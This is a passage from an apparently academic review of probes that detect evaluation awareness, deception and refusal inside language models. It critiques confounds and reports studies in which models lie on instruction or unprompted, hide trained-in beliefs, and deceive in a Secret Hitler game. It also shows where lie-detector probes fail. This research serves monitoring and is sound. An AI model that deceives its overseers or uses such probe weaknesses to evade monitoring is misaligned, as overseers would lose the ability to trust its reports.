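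The 0.8% figure does not generalise to every set of models, since the share was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. The share may be so low for Qwen2.5 partly because those four models are alike. Averaged over all wrappers, their scores differed by at most 0.023, while the scores Manek published for them differed by 0.102. Either way, most of the published difference probably has little to do with how aware each model is.

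### A null for the best layer

Choosing the best layer inflates the score, just as choosing the best of many latents does. The studies that Noël examined calculated an AUROC for every layer and reported the one farthest from 0.5:

score = the maximum over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

A meaningless direction will rarely score zero on this measure. The two classes of prompt differ in so many ways that random directions at a single layer had an average AUROC of 0.599, once values below 0.5 were flipped. If the unflipped values follow a bell curve around 0.5 and searching a network's layers is equivalent to making five independent tries, the best layer will typically reach about 0.69, the same score that Manek published for Qwen2.5-7B. A null distribution must therefore come from repeating the search over layers and keeping the maximum each time.

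Noël used two nulls that differ in what they keep. The label-permuted null adapts Hewitt and Liang's control task. It keeps the prompts, the difference of means and the search over layers, but randomly swaps which answer in each pair counts as "evaluation":

*w* = average of *s*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question *i*, and *s*ᵢ is randomly 1 or −1. Randomising the signs tests whether the labels matter when the rest of the method is unchanged. The random-direction null draws directions at random without using the probe's prompts, so it tests whether any direction would work as well as the probe's.

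The random directions also need to change from layer to layer about as much as real ones do. Noël matched the correlation between neighbouring layers, at 0.89, but the correlation between more distant layers still fell faster for the random directions. Their maximum was therefore taken over more independent values and was usually higher. Noël's own directions scored below the random-direction null in six of seven models and below the label-permuted null in three. Noël relied mainly on the label-permuted null, because a null that is too high can make a real signal look like chance.

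Noël compared the label-permuted null with Manek's published scores for four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's code contains two ways of formatting the prompts and does not record which one produced the results, so Noël tested both. The permuted directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, and exceeded them for the 7-billion-parameter model under both formats. No model's published score was two standard deviations above the null average under both formats. The smallest model's published score was 0.211, while the null average was 0.148 under one format and 0.206 under the other. Some of the published scores may still contain a real signal, but the evidence is inconclusive because the result depends on which format Manek used.

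### What held up after correction

Chaudhary and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.600 between score and model size. Noël could apply only one correction, subtracting the amount expected from choosing the best layer, which lowered the correlation to 0.561. The correlation changed little because that amount, typically 30% of the score, increased only slightly with model size. Testing permuted labels or other wrappers would have required running all 15 models again, so the trend could still depend on the wording of the contrast.

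The choice of models could matter too. Chaudhary and colleagues left out Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, and cited reports that these models had seen benchmark data in training. Leaving them out makes the trend look more general. In Noël's data, small Qwen models outscored large ones under exactly half of the wrappers, so the prompt wording could also have produced the pattern.

Manek's main finding was that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones. Noël found that the best layer is too unstable to support this claim. Resampling the test prompts typically moved it across 26% of the network, and across 83% in the worst case. In the 48-layer, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best score (0.754) came from the first layer, at a relative depth of 0.021. Manek took activations from before each layer's calculations, so at the first layer they are only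 the embeddings of individual tokens. The score can therefore reflect which tokens the prompts contain, but not any understanding of the context.

Neither critic denies that models may represent that they are being tested. Devbunova tested only linear probes on one model and says the results do not show that evaluation awareness is absent. Noël describes the work as a claim about the measurement method.

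### Matched prompt pairs

Researchers build some probes from pairs of prompts that differ only in how they describe the situation. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs in which both prompts gave the same task, but one was from "a real user" and the other from "an AI evaluator". They tested how well the resulting directions separated MASK, an honesty benchmark, from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, in six models. The best layer's AUROC was above 0.7 in every model.

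Matching the pairs makes it less likely that the direction itself represents format. But Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that MASK and WildChat still differ in topic, style and length, and a direction can separate them by any of these. Their control does not rule this out. Random directions had an average AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer, but that average does not show how well a single random direction can do at its best layer. Their probe scores also correlated only weakly with whether a prompt led a model to mention being tested. The strongest correlation in any model was below 0.19, and in four of the six models the correlation was no higher than for random directions.

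Donnelly and colleagues devised a harder test, which a probe cannot pass just by recognising the source of a prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about models that add the symbol "§" to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to use the symbol without discussing evaluations in its reasoning. Each prompt was labelled by whether the model used the symbol, so prompts from the same dataset could have different labels. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the symbol's frequency to below 1% on every dataset tested, which suggests that the symbol depends on more than the prompt's format.

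They built probes on the original model, before this training, and used them to predict where the symbol would appear. The table gives AUROCs just before the model began reasoning. The matched-pair direction comes from the same earlier study as Heidari and colleagues' pairs, and the trained probe is the best of ten probes overall:

| Prompts | Matched-pair direction | Best trained probe |
|---|---|---|
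| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BBH, a set of reasoning tasks | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |

The matched-pair direction did well only on BBH, where the prompt's format predicts the symbol. Every BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. On the other three datasets, the direction was no better than chance.

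These results come from one model with an artificial habit, and that habit depends heavily on format. The model used the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but on only 5.0% of harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench. A probe that predicted the symbol perfectly might therefore still miss most safety tests. Donnelly and colleagues also used the matched-pair direction to steer the model on HarmBench. Steering towards evaluation raised the symbol's frequency from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards deployment lowered it to 0.2%. A direction can thus influence how a model responds to a test without indicating which prompts the model takes to be tests.

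## Lie detectors that track obedience, likelihood and the system prompt

Probes for lying and deception have much the same problem as probes for evaluation awareness, because their honest and dishonest training examples usually differ in more than honesty. The examples often differ in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. A probe trained on them may detect an instruction to lie, a character who lies, or an answer the model would rarely give.

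### Falsehoods, lies and deception

A falsehood is an untrue statement. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Deception means causing false beliefs in others to achieve something. A model that misremembers a date states a falsehood without lying. In a game where every answer must be wrong, a model lies without deceiving anyone. A model that reports that a delivery arrived but omits that half of it was missing can deceive without stating a falsehood.

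In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested whether two deception probes track these differences. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained both on Llama-3.3-70B, one with instructions to be honest or deceptive and the other with role-play scenarios. Gupta and colleagues applied them to harmless responses, including sarcastic remarks, answers in a game of "wrong answers only" and lines an actor was rehearsing. The probes classified 87% to 100% of these as deceptive. When the model translated or paraphrased a lie from a story, the rate was below 36%, so deceptive content alone doesn't explain the high rates. For answers in the character of a medieval peasant, the rate was 96% with the role-play probe and 4% with the instruction probe. The rate was also low for answers in the character of an alien, but the alien in the printed example correctly names Russia as the largest country,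 so there may have been few falsehoods to detect.

### Cues in the training examples

The usual training sets contain simple cues that predict the label:

| Probe | How the honest and deceptive examples differ | Cue that predicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | The same true statement follows an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive | The instruction |
| Role-play | A character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive | The scenario |
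| Did-You-Lie | The system prompt tells the model to be honest or to lie, and a follow-up asks whether it lied | The instruction |
| True and false statements | The model's turn contains a true or a false statement | How likely the statement is |
| DolusChat | Two replies to the same prompt repeat or contradict facts given in it | Agreement with the prompt |

The clearest case is the instruction pair, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes. The researcher takes a true statement, such as one about blue whales, and presents it as the model's own words, once after a prompt to act as an honest person and once after a prompt to act as a deceptive one. The probe trains on the activations for every token except the last five, so the text breaks off before it says anything true or false. The two classes differ only in the instruction.

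Leaving out deceptive examples altogether doesn't solve the problem. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used a game in which a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true answer is also the answer the game prescribes. A probe trained only on conversations with allies therefore receives exactly the same labels whether the researcher means it to detect truth or obedience. With a rival, the two are opposites, so for any such probe

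AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to every rival. At the last layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score did not come from missing information. This holds even though the second probe had about twice as many training examples and, because the prompt states the bit, may have detected only a copy of the prompt.

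Ordinary validation can't show which of the two a probe has learned. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that both classified held-out conversations with allies perfectly. When rivals replaced the allies in those conversations, one probe had an AUROC of 0.080 for truth and the other had 0.986.

### True and false answers under one persona prompt

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts. The 15 personas included five real-world ones, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer; five fictional ones, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*; and five historical ones, such as a medieval physician. The system prompt could describe the persona but not specify its answers.

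Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and wrongly in character. A language model judged the answers, and the first author then checked them by hand.

On Llama's original responses, most probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer came after the assistant prompt and every false one after a persona prompt, so a probe could have scored perfectly by detecting which prompt was used. The true answer was also the more probable one in 83% of pairs.

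Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt. After "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", for example, one copy of the conversation contained the statement that the Moon landing was real, and another the statement that the government had filmed it in Hollywood. Because the prompt is identical for both answers, a probe can't use it to tell them apart. The change also reverses the obedience and likelihood cues, since for a model playing a conspiracy theorist, the true answer is out of character and less probable than the false one. A probe that relied on the prompt alone should fall to about 0.5, while one that tracks obedience or likelihood should fall below that.

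Three probes fell below 0.5. Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie probe dropped from 0.901 to 0.328, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction-pair probe dropped from 0.862 to 0.438. The third, built from one "yes" and one "no" answer to the question of whether the model is a helpful AI, was already close to chance and fell from 0.549 to 0.325. The role-play probe fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819. The DolusChat probe barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901, and it scored 0.934 and 0.955 on the two Gemma models. Its training examples are pairs of replies to the same prompt, which supports the view that the other probes had learned to use the prompt.

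Inserting an answer that the model did not write could itself have lowered the probes' scores. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the assistant prompt instead, where one of them is again out of place. The Did-You-Lie probe then scored 0.991 and the instruction-pair probe 0.819, so inserted text alone does not explain their low scores under the persona prompt.

### Setting truth against three other cues

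Three further tests each make one cue point the opposite way from truth:

- **Likelihood.** The model reads 16 rounds of a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer, nearly all of them answered wrongly. In the next round, the wrong answer is always the more probable one.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The false answer matches her belief.
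- **Compliance.** The system prompt demands an answer in square brackets to a sum such as 7 + 6. The correct answer comes in the wrong brackets, as (13), and the incorrect one in the right brackets, as [11]. Other examples demand round brackets, so the type of bracket is no help.

The table gives selected AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, including scores from the persona data. A score near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the probe then ranks nearly every false answer above the true ones.

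| Probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
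| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Compliance had the strongest effect. Only one earlier probe scored above 0.5 on this test, and its scores on the original persona data were already reversed. The DolusChat probe scored 0.032, meaning it almost always ranked a wrong sum in the right brackets above a correct sum in the wrong brackets.

The likelihood test is easier to pass for the wrong reason. Each round of the quiz prints the correct answer before the model replies, so a probe could succeed by checking whether the reply agrees with the prompt.

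Von Klinski and colleagues attribute these failures to the composition of the training data, but a probe trained on the same data can pass a test on one model and fail it on another. On the compliance test, the DolusChat probe scored 0.032 with Llama, 0.989 with Gemma 3 and 0.355 with Gemma 4.

### A probe trained on disobedient answers

The researchers trained the new probe in the table on simple facts about cities and Spanish words, in both affirmative and negated form, as in the earlier probe for true and false statements. They added questions about chemical symbols for which giving the true answer means disobeying the system prompt. In one, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, with the disobedient "Yes" labelled honest and the obedient "No" labelled deceptive. The model gives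 the obedient answer more than 99% of the probability it divides between the two, so the true answer is also the less likely one in these examples.

The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance mainly show that the training worked, because the researchers designed it to remove those two cues. They say the result is not very surprising. The persona data are a better test because they contain new topics and full sentences. But when both answers come after the persona prompt, the true answer is always non-compliant and unlikely, so the test still favours a probe trained to ignore those cues. The test of persona belief is the most independent of the three, because no training example describes a character's private belief.

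An ablation on Llama shows that the new questions account for only part of the improvement. The original probe for true and false statements read the last token of the statement and scored 0.607 under the shared persona prompt. Reading the token that marks the end of the model's turn raised the score to 0.898. Adding the chat format changed it slightly, to 0.885, and adding the disobedient answers raised it to about 0.975. The disobedient answers mattered more on Gemma 4, where the earlier probe scored 0.215 even with the chat format and the later token, while the new probe scored 0.988.

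The new probe was weakest on fictional personas. For a wizard from Harry Potter, it scored 0.892 with Llama and 0.693 with Gemma 3 under the shared prompt. The researchers suggest that facts about such well-documented worlds may be entangled with facts about the real one.

Another result on Gemma 4 suggests that the three tests don't cover every confound. The Did-You-Lie probe scored at least 0.990 on all three, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. One possible explanation is that a model playing a conspiracy theorist might treat the true statement about the Moon landing as the lie when asked the follow-up question of whether it had lied. The test with Nora wouldn't detect this, because the model doesn't have to adopt her belief.

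### Whether role-played falsehoods are lies

Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant believes, even if the character the model is playing believes it. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a user who receives false medical advice from a model playing a medieval physician may suffer the same harm whether or not the model was sincere in its role. They determine the default belief by sampling five answers to each question under the assistant prompt.

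This definition is reasonable for a monitor of false content, but it uses the word "lie" more broadly than usual. Cooney and colleagues warn that a role-playing model may adopt the false belief, in which case its answer is not a lie. Gupta and colleagues label the medieval peasant's falsehoods honest, so a probe that flagged both the peasant and the physician would be counted as wrong in their study but right in Cooney's.

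The definition also affects what the drop to 0.328 means. If the Did-You-Lie probe detects what the current character believes to be false, it fails to track the assistant's belief but might still detect lies in the ordinary sense. The compliance test avoids this difficulty because it has no persona and the sum has only one correct answer, so its results are stronger evidence against the label "lie" for these probes. A more accurate label for the new probe would be "contradicts what the assistant would normally say".

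### The choice of instruction pair

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B to measure how much the wording of the instructions affects performance. They varied the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens, and scored every probe on the same validation data. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. Noël similarly found that the wording of the contrast could reverse conclusions about evaluation awareness.

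They interpret the result as evidence that instruction pairs capture the intention to deceive instead of the content of a statement. The result fits equally well with probes that detect the instruction itself, since nothing else differs between the classes. A control by Jayabahu favours this second reading. It inserted replies that did not mention the secret bit, so none of them could be a lie about it. Probes could still distinguish which instruction the model had received. High accuracy at distinguishing instructions is therefore not evidence that a probe detects lies.

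The default instruction pair did badly on some kinds of deception. On MASK questions where the model knew the facts, the default pair's probe had an AUROC of 0.374, and a pair about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697. Choosing the best pair for each of ten datasets raised the average AUROC by 0.108, from 0.689 to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should match probes to the type of deception they want to detect. But the researchers chose the best of 23 pairs on the test data, so part of the 0.108 gain is luck. A single pair chosen on separate data raised the average by only 0.032. In experiments on synthetic data, where the researchers knew the type of deception in advance, matched probes also often beat the default.

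### Lies that nobody requested

Developers worry most about models that deceive without instructions to do so. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a study from July 2026, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found that an excellent overall score can hide a failure on exactly these cases. Their probes, trained on DolusChat scenarios, had an AUROC of 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B. They then divided the deceptive responses in the test set by whether the system prompt had contained an instruction to deceive. For each deceptive response, they asked how often the probe scored it above the truthful response to the same scenario:

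| Model and source of the probe's training responses | Unprompted deception |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, its own responses | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, existing responses | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, its own responses | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, existing responses | 0.53 |

The figures for instructed deception were between 0.90 and 1.00. At the threshold used, the probes flagged only 9% of the unprompted cases for the smaller model and 2% for the larger one.

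The composition of the test set explains how the overall score could stay so high. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive responses from the larger model were unprompted, or 4.2%. When positive cases fall into two groups, the overall AUROC is the average of the two groups' AUROCs, weighted by their size. A probe that was perfect on instructed deception and guessed on the rest would therefore score

0.958 × 1 + 0.042 × 0.5 = 0.98

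This is the overall score that Hollinsworth and colleagues reported. For the smaller model, where 9.1% of the deceptive responses were unprompted, the same calculation gives 0.95.

The result doesn't prove that the probes detect instructions, because instructed and unprompted deception also differ in how obvious they are. Most of the unprompted cases misled by omission, euphemism or selective framing. In one, an AI that handled charity shipments disclosed a security failure in nearly the same words as the truthful response, and the probe gave the two almost identical scores. Some of these responses may not be deceptive. A fairer comparison would match instructed and unprompted responses on how misleading human readers found them.

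Other evidence suggests that instructed and spontaneous deception share part of their representation. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with either an instruction to deceive or only an incentive. The directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with 0.011 by chance. A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception.

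The scenarios alone probably don't explain that 0.981. A probe that read only the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer, scored 0.604, so most of the signal appeared in the response. But a probe trained on instructed responses was poor at distinguishing kinds of spontaneous deception. It correctly classified 99.5% of the honest responses, but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. Luikham suggests that probes trained on spontaneous deception transfer better partly because a language model judged each of those responses individually, whereas the labels for instructed responses came from their prompts.

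Lies that a model has learned in training are also harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and used the models' written reasoning to check that they held the belief while denying it. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones for an instruction-pair probe, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The instruction-pair probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, so its threshold was part of the problem. Training was not the only cause, because the instruction-pair probe again did little better than chance when the researchers used a prompt instead to make the model hide the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 in that case.

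They also found an error in how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had set their threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive responses that the original instruction-pair probe detected at a 1% false-positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%. In use, the number of false alarms at a given false-positive rate depends on how rare deception is.

On a new kind of lie, probes can even rate lies as more honest than truthful answers. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested a linear probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Its AUROC was 0.84 when instructions told the model to convince the user of something false about itself, such as being human, but 0.13 when the model denied knowing how to carry out a dangerous task. Obedience could explain the reversal, because safety training encourages the model to deny such knowledge rather than admit it, but Moustafa and colleagues did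 not test this. A probe trained on half of the denials and admissions, using activations from a follow-up question, reached 0.95 on the other half, so the activations did distinguish denials from admissions.

### Latents labelled "deception"

SAE latents come from training without instruction pairs, but their labels can mislead in a similar way. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) examined latents with labels related to deception while models lied in a game adapted from Secret Hitler, a party game in which players hide which side they are on. They gave each model an invented history of the game, told it that it was the secret leader of one side, and had the other players demand to know its allegiance. Lying gave the model the best chance of winning. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

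In Gemma, four latents auto-labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most examples. Only a latent labelled "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably. DeLeeuw and colleagues also used a steering tool on Llama 3.3 70B to strengthen or suppress more than 100 latents related to deception, but the model continued to lie. Suppressing a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

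The study is good evidence that nobody should treat inactivity in these latents as a sign of honesty, but it doesn't show that their labels are wrong. Auto-interpretation describes the texts on which a latent fires, so a label such as "misinformation in news contexts" doesn't imply that the latent will fire on lies in a party game. A latent can respond to writing about deception and stay inactive when the model itself deceives someone. In the terms used earlier, P(concept | firing) may be high for these latents while P(firing | concept) is low.

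The evidence for the secrecy latent is weaker still. The game is about secret roles, so this latent might fire just as much for a player who tells the truth. The main text doesn't report firing rates or compare them with honest play, and the number of games per model ranged from 2 to 30. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The failure of steering is also ambiguous, because other latents may compensate for the suppressed one, and the model may have been choosing the best move in a game whose rules reward lying.

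The study also does not show that SAEs lack information about deception. Moustafa and colleagues found that probes trained on SAE latents performed about as well as probes trained on the original activations. DeLeeuw and colleagues reported that, across 149 prompts about insider trading, latents chosen without regard to their labels separated responses in which the model carried out the trade from those in which it refused. They suggest that these latents capture ethical decision-making. But the latents that differed most between the two groups had labels about quantity fields, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. Such latents could separate the groups simply because one contains the text of a trade.

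## Refusal and harm directions built from unlike prompts

Researchers who look for refusal inside a chat model usually compare requests it should refuse with ordinary requests it should answer. As with the training examples for lie detectors, the two sets differ in more than the labeled property. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known result of this kind, a "refusal direction" in each of 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

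Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from four safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of everyday instructions. They ran these through the model and recorded the activations at the template tokens, which the chat format adds between the user's instruction and the reply. For each layer and template token, they subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one to get a candidate direction. They kept the candidate that most affected refusal on 32 further prompts of each kind without changing much else.

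The harmful instructions also differ from the harmless ones in topic, vocabulary, length and source. Noël found that a classifier using only word counts separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.993, and length alone reached 0.799. As with the evaluation-awareness prompts, a direction could therefore separate the sets almost perfectly without representing the concept in its label. Noël also compared directions with null directions in 11 model-concept combinations covering refusal and evaluation awareness, and only three exceeded the null average by two standard deviations. For refusal, this is weak evidence against the directions, because the scores were already close to 1, leaving little room to exceed the null average by that much.

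### Four properties that usually occur together

A direction built from these prompts might track harmful content, alarming words, a violent or criminal topic, or the act of refusing. These four nearly always occur together in the standard data, but other requests involve some without the others. The first two examples below illustrate XSTest, a set of prompts for finding models that refuse too much, and the rest are invented.

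| Request | Harmful | Alarming word | Violent or criminal topic | Model should decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can I kill a person? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How can I kill a Python process? | No | Yes | No | No |
| How did the conspirators kill Julius Caesar? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| How can I read my wife's messages in secret? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| What did I eat for breakfast today? | No | No | No | Yes, it can't know |

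XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including homonyms, figures of speech, definitions and historical events. It also has 200 unsafe prompts that reuse the alarming words from the safe ones, so a probe that detects only those words should do little better than chance. XSTest controls for topic less well, since a question about killing a Python process is about computing rather than violence. Its labels mark whether a model should refuse each prompt, so separating harm from refusal requires cases where the model refused a safe prompt or answered an unsafe one.

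### Probes compared with the words alone

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four models and compared them with classifiers that saw only the text. On XSTest, Tsatsos held out one type of safe prompt at a time, together with its unsafe counterparts, so the probes had not trained on that type's alarming words. The probes had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931, while the best text classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, scored 0.728, so the activations clearly add information here. A classifier using single words scored 0.679, and one using length scored 0.508.

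The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, where the safe prompts sound harmful but a moderation system judged them benign. Without further training, the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 on these prompts against toxic ones, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, they flagged:

| Prompts | Flagged as unsafe (%) |
|---|---|
| OR-Bench, toxic | 59–81 |
| OR-Bench, alarming but benign | 29–42 |
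| Alpaca, ordinary instructions | 0–3 |

Both real harm and the appearance of harm raise the probes' scores. A researcher who used only Alpaca for the safe prompts, as is standard, would have seen almost no false alarms and might have concluded that the probes detect harm. Some of the apparent errors could come from OR-Bench's labels, which are moderation judgements. Tsatsos also cites an earlier study in which probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing, and classifiers based on word counts did just as well.

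How much activations add over word counts depends on the task. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and transferred them to other models without new labels. For toxicity, word counts reached an AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.976 for the probe on Qwen and 0.926 after transfer to Mistral-7B. For sentiment, word counts reached only 0.83, while the probe scored about 0.97 on both models. The probe for jailbreaking, or attempts to get around a model's safety training, fell from 0.974 on Qwen to 0.669 on Mistral, and the one for content moderation fell from 0.890 to 0.820. Word counts don't depend on the model, so a transferred probe has to beat the same baseline as the original probe, even if its AUROC has fallen.

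Outperforming word counts doesn't prove that a probe detects the concept it is named for, either. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which of a network's features contribute to a probe's score. Two features in the first layer, where the network has done little to combine words, carried most of the signal for toxicity. The most informative feature for sentiment fired almost equally on positive and negative prompts, so it probably detected the kind of text rather than its sentiment. Another feature responded to superlatives, even inside proper names.

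The case for using activations is stronger when the test data differ from the training data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a probe and a word-based classifier to recognise conversations with potentially serious consequences, using the same synthetic conversations for both. On separate evaluation datasets, the word-based classifier did significantly worse than the probe.

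### Directions built from single words

Another approach is to keep the prompt fixed and change one word. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added a harmful word or a neutral word of similar length to the end of 96 prompts, using 24 pairs such as "bomb" and "garden". For each prompt *p* and word pair *w*, they subtracted the activations with the neutral word from those with the harmful one, just before the model's reply. This removes whatever the two versions share, including the prompt's source and the effect of adding any word at all. They then split each difference into four parts:

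*D*ₚ,𝓌 = *μ* + *A*ₚ + *B*𝓌 + *I*ₚ,𝓌

Here *μ* is the average difference, *A* depends on the prompt, *B* depends on the word pair, and *I* depends on the combination. In Qwen3.5-4B, *μ* accounted for 30% of the total squared length and *B* for 15%, so different harmful words change the activations in a partly common way. For prompts and words not used to calculate the direction, 95% of the differences had a positive component along it. Larger components went with larger increases in refusal, with a rank correlation of 0.65 after adjusting for the prompt and the word.

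The direction is more than a list of alarming words. At the added word's position, 70% to 88% of the difference was specific to that word, and the part shared across words became dominant only near the reply. The size of the shift a word caused was also almost unrelated to how far the word's own activations, taken without context, pointed along the direction. The network must therefore compute much of the shift after reading the word.

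The direction could still track either alarming vocabulary or perceived harm, because "bomb" and "garden" differ in both. Zhang and colleagues added ten high-scoring words to harmless prompts that the model had almost always answered. The refusal rate rose 37 percentage points more than it did with neutral words. But in 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have refused because the word made the whole request seem harmful.

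Zhang and colleagues then used the direction to score 71,583 words by adding each one to harmless prompts. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime scored highest, but the ranking depended on the prompts, so a table of "feared words" applies only to the kind of prompt used to make it. One set contained harmless prompts that the model refuses, and its two halves gave similar rankings (correlation 0.95). A second set contained harmless prompts that the model almost always answers, and its ranking correlated with the first set's at only 0.32. The word "bomb" scored higher than 97% of words with the first set and higher than 70% with the second.

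A direction meant to capture refusal may also reflect grammatical form. The forum post *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger* used 20 sets of four sentences, crossing harmful and neutral content with instructions and statements. The sentences included a request for a bomb tutorial and a statement about candles. Across nine models, grammatical form had about eight times as much effect as content on a direction built from phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course". The post's title overstates this result because Arditi and colleagues found a different refusal direction by comparing instructions with other instructions, so grammatical form is a less likely explanation for theirs.

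### How training can tie refusal to a word

If a model refuses because of alarming words, a direction that tracks those words may correctly describe when it refuses, but "harm" would still be the wrong label. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, showed that the composition of training data can make refusal depend on particular words. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, with responses explaining why each request was a problem. In each of five versions, they chose a different keyword and put a stock refusal sentence before the responses to the roughly 51 requests containing it. They tested the models on 50 safe prompts for each keyword. The table gives the share of these prompts that the models answered, and its third column averages the four versions with stock refusals for other keywords.

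| Keyword in the safe prompts | No stock refusals (%) | Stock refusals for other keywords (%) | Stock refusals for this keyword (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80 | 83.0 | 70 |
| Kill | 82 | 82.5 | 76 |
| Money | 60 | 42.0 | 36 |
| Steal | 64 | 65.5 | 52 |
| Shoot | 88 | 88.5 | 72 |

For every keyword, the models answered the fewest safe prompts when the stock refusals were tied to that word. The third column is the fairer comparison because it includes the general effect of adding stock refusals. For "money", that general effect accounts for 18 points of the 24-point drop, and the remaining six points represent only three prompts. For "shoot", the whole drop, about 16 points, is specific to the word.

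Kim and Kim also examined which words most affected the first token of a model whose training responses all began with a stock refusal. The risky words had the most effect in 48 of 79 safe XSTest prompts, compared with none of the 79 in a model trained without the stock refusals. Neither experiment examined a refusal direction, but together they suggest that alarming words can help cause refusal as well as accompany it in the test data.

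### Separate representations of harm and refusal

To separate harm from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), used harmful requests that a model had wrongly accepted and harmless ones it had wrongly refused. They compared the activations for these requests with those for requests the model had correctly refused or accepted. At the last token of the instruction, the misjudged requests tended to group by harmfulness, but at the last template token they tended to group by whether the model would refuse.

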